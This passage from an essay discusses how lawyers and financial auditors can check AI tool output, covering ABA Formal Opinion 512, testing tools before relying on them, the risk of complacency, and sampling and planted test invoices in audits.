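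The main professional rule for American lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. As Williams explains, it advises lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations and to check its output as much as the tool and the task require. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

This is a sensible answer to the verification-value paradox, because it doesn't require a full check every time. A firm could test a tool on 100 contracts from closed deals, with a reviewer whose own accuracy it has measured, and then check only a sample of later contracts. But a lawyer could also use the rule to excuse complacency. If she has seen 58 summaries without noticing an error, she may believe that she has tested the tool, although she may have missed several omissions. The opinion protects clients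 only if "testing" means deliberately checking for errors, rather than not having noticed any, and if a test on summaries doesn't count as a test on legal analysis.

Financial auditors may be best placed to use sampling and a fixed division of labour. They work with a closed set of invoices and payments, so they can have AI match them all and then check a random sample of the matches, including some the tool did not flag. They can also plant false invoices in a copy of the accounts without harming anyone. Deciding whether a company's managers are being honest about a doubtful debt is much closer to a judge's work. For that, an auditor would do better to read the correspondence and write down her own view before consulting the tool.
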